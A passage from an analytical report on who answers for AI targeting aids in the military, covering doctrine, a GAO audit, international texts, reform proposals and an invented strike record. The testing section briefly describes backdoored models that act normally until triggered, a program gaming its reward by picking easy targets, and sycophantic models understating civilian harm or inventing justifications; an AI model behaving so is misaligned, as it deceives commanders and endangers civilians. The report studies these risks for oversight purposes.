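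An earlier Air Force document, Doctrine Note 25-1 of April 2025, deals with AI directly and was meant to bridge existing policy and future needs. ExecutiveGov (2025) reports that the note warns of AI's lack of reasoning and sensitivity to context, and stresses human judgement in high-risk situations. The Army's staff manual came out in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, so it draws on no experience of language models drafting plans in a headquarters.

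The Army has also changed who can advise the commander about software. In December 2025 it announced an AI and machine learning specialism for officers, coded 49B. From January 2026, officers from other branches could volunteer to transfer, and those selected receive graduate-level training in building, deploying and maintaining AI systems.

Such an officer on the brigade's staff could do for the program what the engineer does for the bridge. Before the attack on the warehouse, the officer could have told the commander that the program confuses grain stores with ammunition stores, and advised waiting for a drone. The officer, unlike the program, would have been accountable for that advice.

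The AI officer and the intelligence officer may each leave it to the other to check a mark, so a brigade has to write down which of them verifies the target.

### The October 2026 audit

*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines the government's work on behalf of Congress. It covers Responsible AI, the department's programme for applying its ethical principles to AI from design to use. The chief digital and AI officer is mainly responsible for the programme. Officials told the auditors that the department had 378 uses of AI in February 2026.

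Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, also reported that in the same month the office running the programme had filled three of its ten authorised posts. That is one person for every 126 uses of AI, compared with one for every 38 if all ten posts were filled. Other parts of the department do most of the checking of individual systems, so these ratios do not mean that 378 programs went unexamined. But those other parts turn to this office for guidance.

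According to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the audit also found that the Responsible AI Working Council, the main forum for coordinating the work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, four parts of the department had problems that "would have benefited from collaboration". For example, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating tasks left from the department's 2022 implementation plan, and the Air Force struggled to find out how others had set up their oversight. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter.

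GAO auditors asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that in four cases, respondents said none of the system's requirements matched Responsible AI principles. In three cases, they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. Ten cases are too few to estimate a rate for all 378, and they included uses as different as target recognition and AI agents. Still, the principle that people remain responsible for an AI system has little effect if nobody has turned it into a requirement testers can check.

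GAO recommends that the chief digital and AI officer set the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both. GAO also suggests that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, which implies that recommending them was not enough.

Both recommendations would strengthen the offices that supply commanders with the test results and guidance needed for informed approval, but they don't address what a commander must do with a program's output.

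### Britain, NATO and Australia

The United Kingdom's Joint Service Publication 936 has a wider scope than Directive 3000.09. The version dated 13 November 2024 covers AI across the Ministry of Defence, including software that only advises. Its standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. The ministry's broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, uses the phrase "meaningful human control".

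The terms "oversight" and "control" could lead to different practices when applied to a decision aid. An officer who monitors a program's list and can stop it exercises oversight. Control suggests an ability to shape the result, for example by changing the score at which a building appears on the list. Neither term sets a minimum time for examining a target.

The table compares these rules with those of NATO and Australia and with two international texts.

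| Document | Date | Legal force | Does it cover decision aids? | Who has to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Joint Service Publication 936 | November 2024 | Binding within the defence ministry, but not an act of Parliament | Yes | People with assigned responsibility for a system, and a senior officer for responsible AI in each main defence organisation |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | October 2021, with a revised strategy in July 2024 | Political commitment by the allies | Yes | Humans, with no rank or post named |
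| Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* | 2021 | None, because it is a research report | Yes | Whoever the project identifies as responsible |
| Political Declaration on military AI | February 2023, with a final text that November | Political commitment by the endorsing states | Yes | A responsible human chain of command |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 | December 2024 | Recommendation | Yes | States, which have to apply international law |

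NATO's principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply". This wording, which resembles the US principle of 2020, leaves each ally to decide who is responsible. If a Dutch analyst in a joint headquarters uses an American program to recommend a target to a Polish general, all three countries can endorse the principle and still disagree about who should have checked the target.

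The Australian report gives more practical detail than NATO's principles. It starts with questions such as who is responsible for the AI and how people control it, and offers a checklist for answering them. Unlike Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, which officials must follow, the report does not represent official policy, so an officer who ignored it would not be breaking a rule.

The British approach of naming a senior officer is the most useful of these for accountability, because investigators would know whom to question about how a program entered service. That officer would not be responsible for every target, so a headquarters would still need its own rule on who checks the program's output.

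### The Political Declaration and the United Nations

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but not China or Russia. The final text of November 2023 applies to military AI in general and calls on states to use it within a responsible human chain of command and control.

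The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy contains one of the few international commitments on how people treat a program's advice. Under it, states should train the personnel who use or approve the use of military AI to understand the limits of these systems and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A state that gave its officers a program without showing them its typical mistakes would fall short of this commitment, though no court or inspector can enforce it.

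Under the first version of the declaration, states were to keep humans involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The final text dropped this passage, which resembled the US guidance that NSPM-11 later cancelled.

General Assembly resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use, which includes testing and procurement as well as attacks. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect states' views, focusing on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those weapons have had their own talks in Geneva for years, so the resolution gave decision aids a place in UN discussions that they had mostly lacked.

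In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a further resolution, which arranged informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in 2026. States can use such exchanges to compare their rules and state their positions, but not to adopt obligations. In a separate 2025 resolution, the Assembly called for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so none of this changes a commander's duties under the law of war.

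### The US and Chinese statements of November 2026

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement was a political commitment and covered only that decision, which very few people can make.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December report, China, in its account of the talks, called for keeping AI "always under human control" and did not limit this to military use. Trump said the two countries needed some joint guardrails but gave no details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

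Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. The 2026 commitment, which is broader than the written one from 2024, therefore rests on one official's description. Either government could later dispute what the leaders agreed.

The wording would leave much unresolved even if both sides signed it, because an officer who only nominally approves a decision is still involved in it.

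## Proposed ways to keep someone answerable

Lawyers, think tanks and ethics advisers have proposed ways to fill gaps in the current rules. Each proposal is usually meant to fix one particular failure.

Three texts contain most of the practical ideas. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the think tank IAPS, want the US Defense Department to extend Directive 3000.09 to decision aids. In April 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published recommendations, most of which commanders could adopt without a new directive. The British case study *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations* works through an imaginary program that advises commanders on strategy and tactics. It was developed with Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, to start discussion among project teams, and is not official policy.

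### Nobody answers for the program

When software replaces part of a staff, it may leave no one with the intelligence officer's duty to vouch for the advice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the department name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. That person would usually be the commander who approved the attack. Commanders are already accountable, so the rule would add little unless it also covered the people who prepared the program.

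CSET proposes a different post, a Responsible AI Officer in each unit, modelled on the officers who run military safety programmes. This officer would teach the unit about its software, pass on new information, record mishaps and report them to a higher authority. An earlier version of the proposal, in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), called the post an AI safety officer.

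Neither text requires anyone to sign for the program's settings, such as a strict or loose threshold for marking buildings. An army could have CSET's officer sign a statement giving the terrain the program suits, the score at which a building appears on the list, and the date of the last test, and sign a new one whenever any of these changes. The commander could then use that statement when deciding when and where the unit may use the program. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to make that decision and reverse it when conditions change, much as commanders already tighten or loosen permission to use weapons.

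The post would require one trained officer per unit, in armies that have few to spare. The strongest objection is that it would create a scapegoat. A captain who cannot refuse a program that a general has imposed would become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the program's failures. The officer would need authority to switch the program off, or at least a right to send a written objection to the next higher headquarters, as German chiefs of staff could record their dissent.

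### Nobody can find out what happened

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the department to keep logs of what decision aids produce, including any "chain of thought", the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Probasco and colleagues want units to log how well their systems work, share the results with data scientists and document every harm. They also propose publishing some of the incident reports. Another army might then avoid the same mistake, and a rival government would be less likely to take a malfunction for a deliberate attack.

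The main drawback of logging is the risk to secrecy, because a record of a program's inputs also reveals what an army's sensors can detect. Someone must also have time to read the logs.

The written reasoning is the weakest part of the proposal. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which language models made up justifications that suited the user's expectations, and other research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. An investigator can still use the text as evidence of what the program produced, but showing it to a commander before the decision could do harm. A headquarters might do better to store the reasoning and display the sources.

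A useful log also keeps the exact wording of a forecast. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways of presenting the same one. The first is that there is a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. The second is that in 90 per cent of the cases where observers saw certain signs, unrest followed within a certain number of weeks. A commander who reads the second version can ask how many cases there were.

### Officers pass over warnings

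In the British case study's worst-case scenario, a commander launches an urgent strike on the recommendation of a program that has flawed data about civilian movements. The strike kills many civilians and fails to achieve its military aim. The study proposes that the program display its uncertainties, flag ethical concerns, offer alternatives and encourage the commander to pause. It also suggests that the program could require extra validation before recommending an airstrike. This goes further than a warning, because the commander has no recommendation to approve until someone completes the validation.

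A milder rule would let the commander go ahead after giving a specific reason in a signed statement. At Minab, this could have produced a record of the commanders' reasons for bypassing the reported warnings.

But signing takes time. If 400 targets out of 1,000 carry a warning and each reason takes two minutes to write, the reasons alone take more than 13 hours. Officers would soon be pasting in the same sentence each time. An army would have to reserve the rule for a few serious warnings, such as one about a fixed building that nobody has checked for a year, and drop the warnings that almost always turn out to be false.

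The case study's imaginary program is attractive partly because it would free several staff posts and shrink the forward headquarters, but the officers in those posts would have done the extra validation. This is another difficulty that the case study does not address.

### Reviewers agree too easily

Britain already has some independent review of AI policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, set up in 2021, that offers "scrutiny and challenge" on the ministry's principles and policies. The case study adds independent examiners who would audit a program in realistic and ethically sensitive scenarios for as long as it is in service. Neither the panel nor the examiners would review an individual target, such as a warehouse, before the guns fire.

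A headquarters could set up a small cell of officers to argue against individual recommendations. Software could do some of this work. Probasco and colleagues list testing analysts' findings among the tasks that companies and governments propose for AI, and IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, has a programme for challenging analysts' conclusions. A program could dispute every target on a list, but it would probably repeat the first program's mistakes if it used the same database, whereas an officer can call a patrol to check.

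Four officers, each spending an hour per target, would examine 32 targets in an eight-hour shift, about 3 per cent of a list of 1,000. The cell would therefore be better at finding a pattern of errors than at saving a particular building. The strongest argument against the cell is that colleagues learn to discount people whose job is to object. A commander can reduce this problem by rotating the members and recording how often their objections prove right.

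### Targets arrive faster than people can check them

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the targeting cycle. The US version has six phases, and a target passes through four of them between its development and the attack. Ten minutes of review in each of the four would take 40 minutes per target. For 1,000 targets, that is about 667 hours, or a day's work for 84 people on eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could provide that many people, but it would lose much of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

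Probasco and colleagues take a more flexible approach, in which the speed and number of decisions depend on the risk and the quality of the process. A commander could turn this into a limit on approvals. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one approver may approve at most six targets an hour, and the staff has to choose which six matter most.

*The Autonomous Conductor*, an essay from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, asks whether armies always need the faster tempo. It quotes the engineer Zena Assaad on a "fabricated fear of falling behind" and cites research on people's tendency to act even when doing nothing would be better. A limit on approvals would help counter that tendency.

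The enemy does not face such a limit. An army would have to exempt missile launchers and other targets that could escape or fire, and its staff would then have a reason to classify more targets as urgent. A limit also cannot make officers review each target carefully, since an officer could spend nine minutes waiting and only one reading.

### The program or its users are not ready

A program can fail in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software trained to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, which may perform poorly in Germany or Russia. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) is among the texts that recommend testing and certification standards for military AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want tests funded now, before the department finishes the assessment framework that Congress has ordered. They also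 want realistic "military ranges" for stress-testing decision aids.

Good tests take a lot of work. To be 95 per cent confident that a program marks fewer than one building in 100 wrongly, testers must see it mark 299 buildings in a row correctly. Testing to that standard in each of five kinds of terrain would take nearly 1,500 correct marks, and testers might have to start again with a new version of the model.

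Testing may also miss some faults. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe models that an enemy has altered to behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and research suggests that standard safety measures can fail to detect them. Other faults can arise without tampering. A program rewarded for confirmed targets may learn to select easy, unimportant ones, and a program that has learned to give the answers its users want may understate the likely civilian harm.

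#### Duties on suppliers

An army can use its contracts to impose duties of care that the law typically does not place on software makers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose a department-wide purchasing standard. Suppliers would have to deliver programs that resist manipulation, reliably follow the intent of commanders and operators, and produce readable reasoning that matches how they reached their answers. Suppliers would also have to disclose where nobody can interpret the program. The memo also proposes a compulsory legal review of each decision aid as a means or method of warfare.

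A supplier that broke such a contract would owe the army money, but the families in the warehouse would have no claim under it. Strict terms may also drive away small suppliers and slow updates, which would conflict with the US strategy of fielding new models within 30 days. The term on reasoning is the hardest to enforce, because a supplier cannot honestly guarantee something that researchers do not yet know how to ensure. The duty to declare limits is more useful, because a supplier that knew its program confused grain stores with ammunition stores and kept quiet would have broken a clear promise.

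#### Certifying operators, units and commanders

CSET recommends that operators of decision aids train on the tools' limits, and that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination. It also recommends that armies regularly certify whole units, because a unit's people, software and surroundings change. Probasco and colleagues would include practical experience as well as classroom work in the qualification. They cite a training scheme at the US agency for satellite intelligence as an early model.

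An examination for operators does not test the person who approves the attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways include commanders and technical staff in the training they propose. A commander's examination could include planted errors and record whether the commander asked for the evidence that would expose them. It would mainly require a senior officer's time. The main objection is that a certificate earned on one model may mean little after the supplier replaces that model, and may make its holder more confident.

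### Command instead of control

Since 2014, diplomats and campaigners have discussed autonomous weapons in terms of "meaningful human control", without agreeing on what it requires. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase misleads armies because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage their every action.

Hepworth and colleagues start from Australian doctrine, in which command consists of responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership. Control is narrower and concerns carrying out orders. They would model the relationship between people and capable machines on mission command, in which the commander's intent comes with constraints and a limit on risk.

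The proposal mainly concerns robots, but it can also apply to a decision aid. At the river, the brigade commander would decide in advance what the program is for, which sources it may use, how much danger to civilians is acceptable and when a person must take over. The commander would then answer for the quality of those instructions. This suits how generals work, and would make it harder to hide a bad set-up behind a junior officer's approval.

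Meaningful human command depends on trust, however. Australian doctrine describes trust as running in both directions and treats disciplined initiative as a subordinate's duty. A program may be competent, but it has no duties and nobody can discipline it. Hepworth and colleagues ask whether a machine can meet each principle of mission command, and for several they answer "yes and no". Giving the program good instructions in advance also does not discharge the legal duty to verify the target. Meaningful human command is therefore a sound way to assign responsibility for setting up the program, but somebody must still check the target.

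### Legal authority inside the software

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, want the limits of a commander's authority to be part of the system itself. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture would work in a military setting roughly as follows:

1. The defence ministry registers the AI system and ties it to a legal person, normally the ministry. The entry names an accountable officer and the authority that officer has delegated.
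2. Planners write the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan in ordinary language, and pair the relevant paragraphs with rules that a computer can apply.
3. Before the system acts, a component called a legal interlock tests the act against those rules. It allows the act, refuses it or refers it to a named person.
4. The system records the result, the version of the rules and a digital fingerprint of the data.

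Each delegation can narrow authority but never widen it. For certain kinds of attack, the rules can require separate approvals, for instance from a commander and a legal officer. The idea of an accountable officer comes from Australia's defence policy, which already requires one for every function that uses AI.

The design is most useful for machines that act on their own. The main military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone that must stay within its mission plan after losing radio contact in the mountains. A decision aid acts only through people, but a headquarters could still use an interlock to hold back a strike order until someone attached a second source.

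The interlock can also refuse data if its origin fails a check or its fingerprint shows that it has been altered. That would stop an enemy's forged report. It would probably not have stopped the attack at Minab, because the old database entry that led to the attack was a genuine, unaltered record from the proper agency.

Planners and lawyers would need to do a great deal of work to draft the rules, and some orders are hard to express as rules. For example, somebody would have to choose a number before a computer could apply "enough strength left to hold the junction". Blycha and colleagues leave judgements about civilians and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. They also concede that their system records an approval given without thought but does not prevent it. Tests of the architecture on a supercomputer are still under way, so its claimed benefits are not yet proven.

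### Changing the criminal law

Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt two existing doctrines, without a new treaty. The first is command responsibility. They describe a commander's duties as training subordinates, stepping in to prevent crimes and punishing offenders. For a "digital subordinate", training would mean lawful design, proper testing and correction of errors. Stepping in would mean monitoring the program and overriding it. Punishment would fall on the people behind it. Developers, procurement officers and operators would count as commanders of the part of the system they influence, and a court could convict them based on what they should have known.

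Besides the general objections to treating software as a subordinate, this proposal stretches the idea of control too far. A procurement officer who signed a contract two years ago cannot stop a brigade from shelling a warehouse. Like Delalić, whom the Yugoslavia tribunal acquitted, such an officer may have influence but lacks effective control.

The second doctrine is accessory liability. In 2014 the ICC convicted Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, as an accessory to crimes committed in an attack on the village of Bogoro. He had supplied weapons and other support, knowing what the attackers intended. Scharf and Bazzy would treat an AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and apply similar reasoning to anyone who knowingly contributes to a system with a substantial risk of unlawful harm.

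But Katanga helped a group of people who shared a criminal purpose. A brigade that sincerely wants to hit ammunition stores has no such purpose, even if its program is unreliable, so the comparison with Katanga fails. If a headquarters used a program as cover for shelling families, the new concept would be unnecessary, because the Rome Statute already covers a supplier who knowingly helps.

Scharf and Bazzy also argue that accessory liability would remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works. But a rule that punishes people only for what they knew gives them a reason to stay ignorant. Courts would also have to convict people for what they should have known, which the statute's rules on accessories do not allow.

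#### Strict liability

Some lawyers would go further and convict people without proof of intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence. Scharf and Bazzy reject this because grave crimes have traditionally required moral fault and the Rome Statute requires a guilty state of mind. States would also have to negotiate new treaty rules, which few now want, and might use the talks to weaken the Geneva Conventions.

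Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake have looked to the extended form of joint criminal enterprise for an easier way to hold someone responsible. Under this form, Miletić was found guilty of murders that were a foreseeable result of the common plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that it still requires foreseeability, so it is not strict liability. They add that the tribunal for Cambodia refused to apply it.

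Their objections concern prison sentences and have much less force against compensation. West explains that under the law of state responsibility, a state answers for whatever its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. If it breaks the law of war, it must end the breach, guarantee against repetition and make full reparation, even if nobody has identified the guilty officer. But an injured state usually has to press the claim, and it may be unable to collect.

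### Enforcing the law that exists

West thinks worries about an accountability gap are overblown. Many people are involved in any weapon, and not every civilian death in war is a crime. West is concerned with whether AI makes it harder to hold commanders and states to account. An investigator would ask whether the commander reasonably understood the system, authorised a use that was lawful and fitted the system's purpose, and met a commander's duties when something went wrong.

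On this view, armies should work on what commanders need before they can lawfully rely on a program. West reduces it to predictability, training and discipline, and lists what a commander should know about targeting software:

- how many people or objects on the battlefield are of doubtful status;
- how well the system tells military targets from civilian ones;
- how often the data changes, and how the system weighs new information against old;
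- how far the system leans towards sparing doubtful targets;
- whether it can leave out lawful targets that the rules of engagement protect.

West argues that the commander may not rely on the program if the people in the chain of command could make these distinctions better than it does. The third item would have been the right question to ask about Minab.

The case for relying on existing law is stronger on the rules than on enforcement. An American court-martial can already try an officer for neglecting a duty to check, without treating software as a subordinate, but only if there is evidence and the command is willing to bring the case. Sending reports like the one on Minab to a prosecutor outside the command might improve accountability more than creating a new crime would, although commanders would object that an outsider may not understand the pressures they were under.

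### A sample record

The record below shows how several of these proposals could fit on one page. It covers the program's mark on the grain warehouse. Every name, time, number and quotation in the middle column is invented.

| Entry | Invented detail | Question it would answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Warehouse W-17. The program marked it at 14.02. | Which decision is this about? |
| Program | Version 4.2, in use for nine days, on the loose setting | Had the unit trained on this version? |
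| Officer for the program | Captain Lind, who signed for the loose setting on Monday | Who accepted more wrong marks in return for more real ones? |
| Recommendation | "Ammunition store, score 92. Engage with artillery." | What exactly did the program propose? |
| Screen | Saved copy showing the mark, the score and one satellite picture, with no mark on the clinic next door | What could the approver see, and what was missing? |
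| Sources | A database entry six years old, and a picture from this morning with a label copied from that entry | Were there really two sources? |
| Warning | "No confirmed use for six years." Major Roth dismissed it at 14.05. Reason: "Urgent." | Who knew that the data was old, and why did they go on? |
| Checks | None outside the program. A drone was free until 14.30. | Was another check feasible? |
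| Second review | Lieutenant Sand agreed after 11 seconds | Did the second reviewer do any separate work? |
| Changes | Roth deleted "contents unknown" from the summary | Did the commander hear about the doubt? |
| Decision | Colonel Weiss approved at 14.09 after 20 seconds. Reason: "Threat to the crossing." | Who decided, and on what grounds? |
| Result | Guns fired at 14.16. Thirty dead, no ammunition. | Should the unit stop using the program's other marks? |

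The software could fill in most of this automatically, and the officers would write only the reasons. An investigator would probably start with Roth, who dismissed the warning and deleted the doubt, and might never get to Lind's setting without the entry for the program.

Times on a screen are imperfect evidence. Weiss might have discussed the warehouse for ten minutes before opening the file, so the army should treat a short time as a reason to ask questions. It also needs the same page for every recommendation officers reject, because otherwise nobody can tell whether Weiss ever refuses one. A copy should go outside the brigade at once, since the people named in the record have the strongest motive to change it.

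### When more signatures do not help

Lind, Roth, Sand and Weiss each signed off on part of this attack, but none of them sent the drone. Many of the proposals would add another signer, such as an accountable officer, a second reviewer, a lawyer or an examiner. Each signer may take less care because of the others, which would make the problem of many hands worse.

Suppose again that 50 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, and that reviewers catch errors independently of each other.

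| Reviewers | Chance that each catches an error | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| One, working carefully | 80 per cent | 10 |
| Two, both equally careful | 80 per cent | 2 |
| Two, each relying on the other | 50 per cent | About 13 |
| Three, each relying on the others | 40 per cent | About 11 |

In this example, three relaxed reviewers do slightly worse than one careful reviewer, although the file looks three times as safe. The chances in the last two rows are assumptions, and an army would have to measure its own. Real reviewers may do even worse if they overlook the same things.

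The proposals most likely to avoid this weakness change what people know or how much time they have. Having someone check the building before the program shows its recommendation produces new evidence, as does a test on local terrain. A limit on approvals gives people more time, but doesn't ensure that they use it. Adding an accountable officer or a second reviewer helps only if that person has separate work to do.

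An army could therefore give each signer a different question. Lind would sign for the program's setting, Sand for what the building is used for today, and a lawyer for whether the expected harm is lawful. Weiss would read those three answers and then sign for the decision to attack. Sand could not answer by looking at the program's mark and would have to call the patrol or send up the drone.

Exercises with planted errors can also show whether a required signature is worth keeping. Umpires could run the same exercise with and without the second reviewer and count how many wrong targets are sent to the guns. If the number stays the same, the army should take that officer off the approval form and assign them to check buildings instead.
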